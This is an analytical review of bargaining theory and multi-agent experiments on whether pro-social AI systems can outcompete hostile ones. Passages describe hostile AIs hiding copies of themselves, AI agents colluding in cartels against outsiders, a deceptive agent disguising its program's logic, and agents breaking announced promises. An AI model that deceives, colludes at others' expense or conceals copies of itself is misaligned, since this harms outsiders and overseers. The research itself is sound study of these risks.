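Fearon argued that opponents can't simply share what they know because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Sharing the truth can also weaken the side that shares it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Japan had reason to think that Russia underestimated the Japanese army, but the Russians wouldn't have believed mere assurances, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made victory less likely. An AI that knows of a secret flaw in its opponent's software has the same problem, since the opponent will repair the flaw as soon as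 it learns of it.

Opponents may also agree about their relative strength but not trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Tit for tat doesn't help here, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

A large enough advantage from striking first can rule out peace. Suppose the stronger AI wins 85% of the time if it attacks first and 55% of the time if its opponent does, and that fighting loses each side a tenth of the value of what they are fighting over. The stronger AI will hold off only if a peaceful split gives it at least 0.75 of that value, and its opponent will hold off only if the stronger AI gets at most 0.65. No split satisfies both, even though both would prefer many splits to war. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had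 often been large enough to cause war on their own, even in 1914, but thought they could make other problems worse. It is uncertain whether his doubt would apply to software attacks that can disable an opponent within minutes.

Shifts in power create another reason to fight. Suppose that a pro-social bloc and a hostile bloc divide an income of 1 unit a year, and each values a unit of income next year at 90% of a unit this year. An unending income of 1 unit a year is worth 10 units today. If they go to war, each side loses 1 unit in total and the winner takes all future income. The hostile bloc has a 10% chance of winning a war fought this year, but a 40% chance if the war is fought next year or later.

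The pro-social bloc can expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 units from attacking now. If it waits, its rival will be strong enough next year to demand half of the income from then on. Even if the rival gives up its whole share this year, the bloc can expect only 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 units from peace. It therefore attacks, and its rival can expect 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 units.

Both would have been better off if the rival could have credibly promised to take only 10% a year forever, since that would be worth 9 units to the pro-social bloc and 1 to the rival. The rival may therefore suffer most from its inability to make credible promises. However, it has no reason to make this promise if it knows that the pro-social bloc will never attack first, because it can wait a year and take half.

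*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to countries and concludes that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one country develops superintelligent AI. Sources of power can be especially difficult to divide, a problem Fearon later took up in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). Data centres are a good example for AI systems, because a bloc that hands some over weakens its position in later negotiations.

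Some prizes are also hard to divide, such as sole control of a powerful system. Fearon found this the least convincing explanation for war, since opponents can usually compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. He mentions Mafia bosses who apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Two AIs could hold a lottery that gave each the same chance of winning as a war would, and avoid the losses from fighting, but they would still face the problem of committing the loser to accept the result.

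None of these obstacles makes war inevitable. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that chance partly determines whether a particular dispute leads to it. Readable code and verifiable promises could make it easier for AIs to reach a deal, but an AI that reveals its code to prove its honesty may also show opponents how to attack it.

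### Merging goals, and who pays for the bargain

Some writers on AI, including Wei Dai, have suggested that opposed AIs could avoid these problems by merging. The AIs would jointly build a successor that pursued a combination of their goals, then transfer their resources to it and shut themselves down. None of the original AIs would be left to break the agreement, and the successor could use each resource for whichever goal that resource served best.

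The successor's goals need careful design. Suppose it gives paper clips a weight of 0.6 and human welfare a weight of 0.4, and each unit of resources produces one unit of either. It would spend everything on paper clips, because each unit spent on them would contribute 0.6 instead of 0.4. The parties could instead fix the shares in advance, or have the successor value each additional unit of a good less than the last. With logarithmic values, for example, it would spend 60% on paper clips and 40% on welfare.

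Building the successor also requires much of the trust it is supposed to make unnecessary. Each side has to check that the new system has the agreed goals, and whichever transfers its resources first risks betrayal. Either side might also hide a copy of itself that later resumes its old plans. The two sides could also fail to agree on how much weight each side's values should get. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands half of the influence over a successor's values, while the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Even a conditional agreement not to use the device might leave them fighting for control.

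A successful merger would also make the antisocial goal permanent. If that goal was to gain resources at other people's expense, the successor would keep pursuing it, using its agreed share and the pro-social side's former abilities. Neither side would have won in terms of population share, and the harm the successor did would depend on what the agreement prohibited.

Deals between powerful agents can be efficient for them and bad for everyone else. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. No seller can then attract business by charging less, so all of them can charge the monopoly price, even though the promise sounds good for customers. AI agents that could read each other's code might enforce such a cartel without a written agreement.

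In Fearon's model, the prize may include things that belong to people outside the negotiations. If those people can neither win a war nor make one more damaging to the parties, the parties have no strategic reason to leave them anything. What they get then depends on how much bargaining power the pro-social AI has and how much of it the AI is willing to use on their behalf.

A pro-social AI would have to concede least to protect things that matter a great deal to people but little to the hostile AI. If a hostile AI would give up 1% of its resources by leaving the Earth alone, a pro-social AI could offer it 2% in return, and both would gain. But a hostile AI that learned how much its opponent valued the Earth could demand far more than 2%, or threaten the Earth in the next negotiation.

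## Repeated games and selection among language models

Theories of bargaining and evolution assume that agents either reason perfectly or follow simple rules. Language models do neither, so researchers have put them into the games these theories study to see how they play, and then let the agents with higher payoffs become more common. The experiments in this section add no contracts, fines or other enforcement, so if exploiters do badly, it is because of how the other agents play.

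Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024 with a repeated donation game. In each of ten generations, the half of the agents that earned more survived and advised newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises the results: cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and showed no reliable rise with Gemini 1.5. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that selection might not explain these changes. If a model writes a slightly kinder strategy each time it receives advice, cooperation will rise even if survivors are picked at random.

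### Strategies written to order

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* by fixing all the strategies before selection began. Models that choose one move at a time can overlook simple patterns, such as an opponent that copies their moves, so the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies in plain language. ChatGPT-4o then turned these strategies into code.

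Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies from each of three prompts. The default prompt described the game directly. The refined prompt had the model criticise and rewrite its draft. The story prompt disguised the game as, for example, a trade negotiation.

The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators scored 3 points each and two defectors scored 1 each. If only one agent defected, it scored 5 and the cooperator scored 0. Each of the 12 agents in a population had an attitude instead of a fixed strategy, and before every 1,000-round match it drew at random one of the 25 strategies matching that attitude. After all the agents had played each other, a Moran process replaced one agent with a copy of another, and high scorers were more likely to be copied. This cycle repeated until all 12 agents had the same attitude.

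The table shows what each kind of agent earned per round against each opponent with ChatGPT-4o's default strategies.

| Opponent | Aggressive agent earns | Cooperative agent earns | Neutral agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

Aggressive agents outscored cooperative ones by 2.09 to 1.55 when they played each other, but cooperative agents scored 3.00 when they played among themselves. The neutral strategies were almost indistinguishable from the cooperative ones, since both usually cooperated first and then played something like tit for tat. In populations that began with four agents of each attitude, the aggressive ones took over in 14% of 100 runs, compared with the 33% expected if attitude made no difference.

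When eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, they took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly their initial share. This is because aggressive and cooperative agents earned about the same in that starting mix. Across its 11 matches, an aggressive agent earns 7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26, or about 21.4 points per round. A cooperative agent earns 8 × 1.55 + 3.00 + 2 × 2.99, also about 21.4. With nine aggressive agents, the aggressive ones earn more, so this population started at its tipping point.

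Claude 3.5 Sonnet was worse at being aggressive. Its default aggressive strategies earned 1.42 per round against cooperative ones, which earned 1.41, because both sides soon got stuck in mutual defection. The aggressive strategies took over in 4% of runs when they started as half the population and 36% when they started as two-thirds. Claude often refused to write aggressive strategies for a story about academics who could hide findings from a colleague, but it complied when the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

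Refinement raised the payoffs of aggressive strategies. ChatGPT-4o's refined aggressive strategies scored 2.57 per round against cooperative ones, mainly because the aggressive strategies now cooperated more often. Willis and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous because it narrows the gap between aggressive and cooperative attitudes.

Errors also generally helped aggression. With Claude's refined strategies, aggressive takeovers from an even start rose from 16% to 37% when each move had a 10% chance of flipping. The researchers suggest that agents find it harder to justify retaliation when a defection may have been an accident.

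### What changed with newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. He predicted that cooperative strategies would keep their advantage, that better reasoning would make aggression more profitable, that providers would differ, and that newer models would handle errors better. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents. Each range covers the three prompts, and the last two models listed are the ones from 2025.

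| Model | Even start | Even start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23 | 24–29 | 12–59 | 60–64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24 | 20–40 | 24–65 | 61–77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27 | 31–36 | 36–62 | 63–70 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12 | 14–31 | 22–46 | 52–66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–16 | 15–37 | 36–50 | 41–61 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13–19 | 16–28 | 35–66 | 59–63 |
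| If attitude made no difference | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Cooperative strategies kept their advantage. When populations started with equal shares of each type of agent and there were no errors, the most common result was an all-cooperative population in ten of the 12 combinations of new model and prompt, and an all-neutral one in the other two. Without errors, aggressive agents never took over more often than their starting share would predict. They took over most often, 77% of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in populations that began two-thirds aggressive and were subject to errors.

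With the default prompt and an aggressive majority, takeovers fell from 66% with ChatGPT-4o to 22% with GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 36% to 12% between the two versions of Claude. The payoffs suggest that part of this drop comes from cruder aggression rather than progress. GPT-5.4 Mini's default aggressive strategies hardly ever cooperate. Cooperative strategies retaliate, so the aggressive ones earn only 1.08 per round against them, about half of what ChatGPT-4o's earned.

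Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote much better aggressive strategies when it revised its drafts. They earned 2.82 per round against cooperative strategies, which earned 2.77, and they took over in 59% of runs that started from a majority. Zúñiga Bolívar found that revision made aggressive strategies more competitive in all four models. He found no consistent change from the older models under the other two prompts, so his second prediction was only partly right.

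Aggressive strategies that compete better can also be less harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refined aggressive agents earn 2.43 points per round from each other, not far below the 3 points of full cooperation, while GPT-5.4 Mini's default aggressive agents earn 1.02. The refined strategies are the greater threat to cooperators if "prevail" means gaining population share, but a population taken over by the default strategies is much worse off, which matters more if "prevail" means limiting harm.

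Zúñiga Bolívar concluded that the provider was the strongest correlate of the results but warned against treating it as a cause, and his data support that caution. With the default prompt and an even start, the only significant differences were between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other three models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. He also had each provider's model turn its own strategies into code, whereas ChatGPT-4o had coded all the strategies in 2025, so some of the differences may reflect programming ability.

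The ranking of providers by cooperativeness also varies between experiments. OpenAI's model was the least cooperative in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, but its GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of these four. *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports that cooperative equilibria also differ between Chinese AI labs.

The evidence on errors was inconclusive. Errors cut all-cooperative outcomes by an average of 6 percentage points across the three prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 points with its predecessor, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Running the selection process 500 times also gives precise results only for the strategies each model happened to write, and another set might behave differently.

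### Models that choose every move

In both of these studies, the models wrote the strategies but didn't play. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models choose every move and explain it. They ran seven tournaments with the same payoffs. In six of them, one model from OpenAI and one from Google competed against ten standard strategies such as tit for tat. Each contestant started with two copies and gained or lost copies after each phase depending on how well it scored.

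The prompt told the models to maximise their own total score and gave the chance that the match would end after each round. With these payoffs, constant cooperation is the best response to tit for tat only if the chance of another round is at least two thirds. Cooperation therefore makes sense when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less when the game was more likely to end. It cooperated in 85% of its moves when the chance of ending was 10%, 77% when it was 25%, and 2% when it was 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of its moves, respectively. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third of five phases. The final population was 16 copies of Gemini and eight of a version of tit for tat that opens with defection.

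Gemini beat GPT-4o mini in that tournament by more than their average scores of 2.21 and 2.17 points per move suggest. GPT-4o mini played only in the early phases, when there were still cooperators to meet. Gemini's average includes the later phases, when most of its opponents were copies of itself and also defected. Gemini had increased its share of the population by making it hard for any player to score well.

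The headline of 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say* refers to this collapse, which happened in one tournament that the researchers ran once. When the chance of a match ending was only 10%, GPT-4o mini rose from two copies to three while Gemini stayed at two.

In the tournament with these two models and a 25% chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost a copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a balance between cooperation and exploitation, but it may result from their rounding rule. A strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain a third, or about 13% below average to lose one, so smaller advantages could never accumulate.

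The last tournament pitted three language models against a random player and a Bayesian program, which guesses its opponent's strategy and plays the best response. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. The table shows how often each contestant cooperated after a round in which one side had exploited the other, and how many copies it had at the end, having started with four.

| Contestant | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after exploiting | Final copies |
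|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 32% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% | 6 |
| Bayesian program | 4% | 48% | 6 |

GPT-4o mini also lost ground here, which Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute to its trusting nature. But Claude 3 Haiku was more forgiving and ended with more copies, so forgiveness alone can't explain the result. Claude also returned to cooperation more readily after exploiting an opponent, which may have helped it avoid some long runs of mutual retaliation. The final counts differed by only one to three copies, so chance may have decided the order.

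The models' explanations support the idea that Gemini paid more attention to time. In a sample of about 3,200 explanations from all seven tournaments, two of which used older models, about 95% of those from Google's models mentioned the length of the match, compared with 76% of those from OpenAI's. Gemini rarely cooperated when the chance of ending was 75%, but in one case it did so after estimating that the match would last four rounds, when the true average was 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such cases as evidence that the written reasoning affects the choice, because a model that had already decided would have had no reason to make that error.

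### Larger groups

An agent in a two-player game can punish a defector without hurting anyone else, but this is much harder in an anonymous group. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three group games, instructing them to be either "collective" or "selfish" (or a synonym). Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

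In the public goods game, each player can put 1 unit into a pot that doubles and is shared equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the group give up 1 unit each, and nothing otherwise. In the common resource game, each player either harvests a shared stock moderately or takes twice as much. A full stock recovers completely if everyone harvests moderately, but if everyone takes double for one round, the stock is permanently destroyed.

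The researchers simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. The users played in random groups of four or 64, and then each user compared their payoff with that of a random peer. The more the peer had earned relative to them, the more likely they were to adopt the peer's model and attitude. The table shows the averages after 2,000 generations. Welfare is the users' total payoff, scaled from 0% for the worst possible result to 100% for the best.

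| Game | Selfish, groups of 4 | Selfish, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% | 89% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 82% | 91% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 44% | 81% | 91% | 15% |

The same model can end up mostly cooperative in one setting and mostly selfish in another. In the common resource game with groups of four, 7% of users ended with a collective Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1% with a selfish one. With groups of 64, the figures were 9% and 38%. The share of Claude's users who ended with the selfish version rose from about one in eight to about four in five.

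The contrast between experiments is even sharper for GPT-5.4 Mini. In Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player games, its refined strategies produced an all-cooperative population in 70% of runs from an even start. In the collective-risk game with groups of 64, selfish versions of GPT-5.4 Mini made up 80% of the whole population. Testing how cooperative a model is in one game is therefore a poor way to predict which of its strategies will spread in another.

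Part of the explanation is that an agent gets back half of each unit it contributes to the public good in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Retaliation is also less precise, because an agent that stops contributing hurts the other contributors as well as the free riders.

Willis and colleagues attribute the survival of cooperation in small groups to group selection, but reciprocity may be more important. If half of the users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of collective users, and these groups will do very well. A group of 64 will almost never be entirely collective. These lucky groupings should matter less when agents play more games per generation, yet raising the number of games from four to 16 hardly changed the results. Reciprocity is more likely in small groups because each player responds to fewer opponents. In a group of four,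 it responds to only three, so it is more likely to reciprocate when one of them cooperates.

As with the aggressive strategies, the share of selfish users doesn't measure how much harm the agents do. Gemini's selfish strategies often begin by cooperating. In the common resource game with groups of four, 44% of users were selfish, including the 41% of all users who had Gemini's selfish strategies, yet welfare still reached 91%. In the same game, groups of 64 that used only Gemini's collective strategies achieved half of the possible welfare.

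Collective strategies can also be too generous. In the collective-risk game, contributions beyond the required half benefit nobody, but many collective agents kept making them. Selfish agents could therefore keep their own unit without endangering the reward, which made selfishness more attractive to imitators.

Population size affects which models succeed, independently of group size. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a collective-risk game in which selection acted on the models themselves. When the population was no larger than one group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least, even though groups then reached their target less often. Once the population reached seven or eight agents, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead if the risk was moderate or high.

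In a very small population, an agent can increase its share of the population by leaving its few rivals worse off than itself, which is also why extortioners persist there. In a larger population, it has to keep up with agents in other groups that may be cooperating successfully. Together, the two studies suggest that cooperators do best in large populations that interact in small groups. However, the winners in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the candidate models.

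### Roles, rules and familiar games

These experiments are useful for comparing conditions because researchers can hold the strategies constant while changing the errors or group size. Developers can also read and test a written strategy before they deploy it. But the experiments are much weaker evidence about whether pro-social AI systems would defeat antisocial ones.

One reason is that a model asked to write an aggressive strategy is following instructions rather than expressing its own values, and may write a cooperative one a moment later. An antisocial AI exploits others only when doing so benefits it, so it would cooperate in a 1,000-round match against a strategy like tit for tat. Aggressive strategies that die out may therefore be losing to antisocial agents that are better at pursuing their own interests.

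GPT-4o mini's persistent cooperation is ambiguous for a similar reason. A pro-social agent might knowingly accept a lower score to avoid exploiting others, which would clearly show how restraint can put it at a disadvantage. But the prompt asked for the highest possible score, and the model often explained its cooperation as a way to build trust, even though the match was probably about to end, so it may just have misjudged the game.

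The games also leave out most of what makes hostile AI dangerous. A player has two moves, and it can't disable its opponent, hide a copy of itself or take control of the scoring. In the two-player games, a betrayed cooperator loses 3 points in that round and can retaliate in the next round if the match continues. None of these games includes outsiders who might suffer from the players' cooperation.

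Familiarity is another problem, because models learn from many texts that describe the prisoner's dilemma and its best-known strategies. In 2025, Willis and colleagues disguised the game with stories, but the models still wrote recognisably game-theoretic strategies. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory can't explain their results, because the models faced unfamiliar opponents and played differently despite presumably having learned from the same literature. This is a reasonable argument that the models do more than recite, but it doesn't show how they would behave in a real negotiation that they don't recognise as a game.

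Models can also respond to the size of the payoffs, even though multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the best choice in a single game unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five models, taken together, became more cooperative as payoffs grew from small values to ordinary whole numbers. In simulations of evolution in a finite population, larger payoffs reduced cooperation because they strengthened selection and helped defectors spread. Cooperation observed at one payoff size may therefore not carry over to much smaller or larger stakes, either in a single model or in a population.

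## Experiments that add contracts, reputation, punishment or readable code

In the experiments described so far, a language model's only defence against exploitation was to stop cooperating. Other researchers have added binding contracts, public records, fines or programs that can read each other's code, and measured whether cooperation survives among selfish or deceptive agents. The effects of these changes range from very small to large.

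### Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several mechanisms on the same games and models. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons before it answers. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, so it had reason to cooperate only if it expected to gain by cooperating.

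The experiments used four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing. The public goods game has three players, and the shared pot grows by half. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other until both charge the lowest possible price.

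When the models played these games once, with no added mechanism, all but GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

The simplest mechanism is repetition. After each round, the same players have an 80% chance of playing again, and they see what happened in the last three rounds. With these payoffs, a 50% chance is enough to make cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma. The reputation mechanisms instead give each player a new partner every round. In one version, a player sees only its partner's recent games. In the other, it also sees the recent games of the partner's earlier partners, which can reveal whether a defection was a justified punishment.

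Under mediation, a player can hand its decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knows. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. Two players who delegate earn 2 each, and a player who refuses when the other delegates earns at most 1. Delegating is therefore never worse than deciding for oneself.

Contracts let players commit to transfers of points that depend on what they do. Suppose a contract makes anyone who defects against a cooperator give that cooperator 2 points. The defector keeps 1 of its 3 points, and the cooperator has 2. Cooperating now earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1.

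The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, all voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal. The table shows average payoffs across the four games, on a scale where 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares of the six models.

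| Mechanism | Equal shares of all models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

These differences surprised the researchers, who had proved that contracts, mediation, repetition and the fuller reputation system can all sustain cooperation among rational players if repeated games are likely enough to continue. In the proof, everyone cooperates until somebody deviates, and then everyone defects. But universal defection is also an equilibrium under each mechanism, so the proof doesn't determine which result real models will reach.

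Contracts probably did best because they require the least guesswork. A good contract makes cooperation the best choice regardless of what others do, and 94% of the contracts that models proposed for the public goods game did this. Under reputation, an agent has to guess how strangers will behave, and 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies.

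Access to reputation also did not lead the models to reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini models defected in at least half of its first rounds, so many agents had a bad record from the start.

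Longer records made cooperation less common. So did a higher chance of further rounds, which in theory should encourage cooperation. These results are discouraging for proposals such as Brin's that rely on AIs knowing each other's past conduct. However, Tewolde and colleagues let each agent draw its own conclusions from the record and did not test a shared rule for deciding who deserves a good reputation.

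Selection magnified the effect of the rules. Without a mechanism, it eliminated the more cooperative agents, such as GPT-4o, and reduced everyone's payoff. With repetition, mediation or contracts, reliable cooperators became more common, and the researchers report cooperative outcomes 90% to 100% of the time by the end. GPT-4o still became less common, this time because it sometimes recognised that delegating to the mediator was its best choice but chose at random to stay unpredictable.

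These results show that suitable rules can make selfish agents cooperate, which limits harm without increasing the pro-social share of the population. They don't show pro-social agents defeating antisocial ones, because all six models had the same selfish instructions. The games also contain no outsiders, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could help agents collude at other people's expense.

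Contracts can also favor some players over others. When all models had equal shares of the population, the Gemini version that doesn't reason averaged 114% of the full-cooperation payoff under contracts, while Claude averaged 56%. Payments between players make such unequal payoffs possible, and the researchers describe Claude as sometimes overly nice. Claude's average rose to 80% after selection, when there were fewer defectors to take advantage of it.

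### Fines and votes at a shared lake

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) left more of the enforcement to the agents. In their simulation, ten agents play villagers who fish from one lake. In each round, an agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, eats a fixed amount of fish, and may fine another agent. It then revises its personal strategy, proposes a rule for the community and votes on the proposals. The agents see each other's effort and payoffs, but nobody tells them how their fishing affects future stock.

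The lake holds up to 300 fish. After the day's fishing, the remaining *R* fish increase by

*r* × *R* × (1 − *R*/300),

where *r* is 0.2 in a harsh environment and 0.6 in a rich one. Growth is fastest at 150 fish, when the lake produces 15 new fish per round in the harsh environment and 45 in the rich one. Each villager can therefore sustainably catch at most 1.5 or 4.5 fish per round. Overfishing destroys the stock, but a villager who catches too little starves. A run ended when the lake was exhausted or the first villager starved, and otherwise after 50 rounds.

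The researchers first tested the simulation with simple rule-following agents. When they switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed sooner than when they left it on. Altruistic groups, which fished less, lasted longest in the harsh environment. In the rich environment, mixed groups did best, and selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones because they caught enough to eat.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fishing less. According to the list of parameters, altruists punished violations at most 10% of the time and selfish agents 40% to 50%, although the text says altruists were more willing to punish. The list also specifies that agents lost nothing by punishing, which removes the second-order free-rider problem.

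The main experiment used seven language models, with ten runs for each combination of model, environment and type of group. Each agent started with a motto, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for an altruist or "Take as much as you can before others do" for a selfish agent. It could change its strategy as it learned from events.

In the harsh environment, altruistic groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o outlasted selfish ones. Groups of smaller models collapsed early regardless of how they started. In the rich environment, the smaller models often survived longer when they started selfish, because some altruistic groups under-harvested and starved. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds whatever their starting motto. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, especially when its agents started selfish.

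In the rich environment, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, while the starting proportion of altruists accounted for 2%. In the harsh environment, the proportion of altruists had no statistically significant overall effect, but its effect differed between models.

The starving altruists show unusually clearly how restraint can harm a group, since their groups had no selfish members to exploit them. They failed to notice that they could safely catch more fish. However, the measure is strict, because a single death counts as the collapse of the whole group even if the lake is full of fish.

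DeepSeek-R1 was better at adjusting. In one example from the rich environment, its agents began with a rule of maximum effort, cut effort to 0.6 by round 10, and later allowed up to 0.65. They also adopted a rule that villagers should pay into a common fund for those at risk of starving, but the simulation didn't allow such payments.

Gupta and colleagues also tested which parts of the system helped groups survive, using DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Groups lasted 27.1 rounds on average when agents could vote on a common rule but couldn't learn from each other's results, 17.6 rounds when they could learn but not vote, and 16.2 when they could do neither. The average across all set-ups, including the full system with both, was 21.0 rounds. If each set-up had the same number of runs, groups in the full system lasted about 23 rounds on average.

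Voting alone did slightly better than voting combined with social learning. The difference was greatest for groups that started out selfish, which lasted 38.2 rounds with voting alone. A villager who overfishes looks successful until the stock runs low, so learning from successful neighbours can spread overfishing. Selecting AI systems by their short-term results can spread destructive behaviour in the same way.

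The researchers didn't switch off punishment for the language models, so it isn't clear how much the fines contributed to these survival times.

### Programs that read each other's code

In theory, selfish agents that meet only once can still cooperate if they act through programs that read each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) examined whether language models can read and write such programs.

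They began with 239 existing strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly in 88% of cases. When the researchers replaced all the meaningful names in the code with random strings, it was still right 84% of the time. Models can therefore understand short programs from their logic alone, though not reliably.

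In the main experiment, the open-weight model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for three types of agent. The payoff-maximising type had to score as many points as possible. The cooperative type had the same aim but was not to deceive or harm its opponent, though it could defend itself. The deceptive type was allowed to mislead its opponent, including through how its code looked.

Each pair of agents played ten matches of ten rounds. Before each match, each agent saw its opponent's program from the previous match and wrote a new program of its own. During the match, each program could also read the other's current code.

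One of the games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour. A cooperative player therefore collects only coins of its own colour.

All three types generally did best against cooperative agents, which the other two types exploited to a moderate degree. Deceptive agents didn't substantially outperform their opponents in either game. Replicator dynamics produced a different result in each game:

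| Game | Result of selection |
|---|---|
| Coin Game | Payoff maximisers take over from any mixed population |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperative and deceptive populations are both stable |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the starting mix therefore determines which type prevails. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation does better in this game because a short program like tit for tat can protect it. A good cooperative strategy for the Coin Game is harder to write because it must combine reciprocity with planning moves on the grid.

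A deceptive program has to contain the instructions it will carry out, so the agent writing it can only make them harder to understand. One deceptive agent wanted to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It planned to hide this behind helper functions with bland names and a decoy function that looked like a simpler strategy. The finished program kept the bland names but left out the decoy, so a careful reader could still see how it predicted the opponent's moves.

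Reading code may have done little to sustain cooperation. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they relied more on previous moves. Programs for the prisoner's dilemma also became simpler over time and closer to tit for tat. The cooperative type may therefore have succeeded because of repeated play, which can sustain cooperation without readable code.

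In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents to write programs that would cooperate with similar programs. The agents couldn't coordinate in advance, yet their programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, a program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This approach is more robust than writing programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. But nobody in the test tried to exploit it by writing a program that merely looked similar.

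### Promises that nobody enforces

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when agents can make promises but don't have to keep them. In each round, five agents privately write down a plan, announce in turn what they will do, and then choose an action. Afterwards, they see what everyone announced, did and earned, and rate how much they trust each of the others. If an agent acts against its announcement, its private plan can show whether it already intended to do so when it made the announcement.

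The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games, each lasting ten rounds. In the diner's dilemma, friends split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. In the El Farol game, an evening at a bar is fun only if fewer than half the players go. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player must give up a reward so that the rest avoid a large loss. In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. The other two were a fishing game and a public goods game.

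The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups where every agent ran the same model. The figure in brackets is the share of those broken announcements that the agents had planned in advance.

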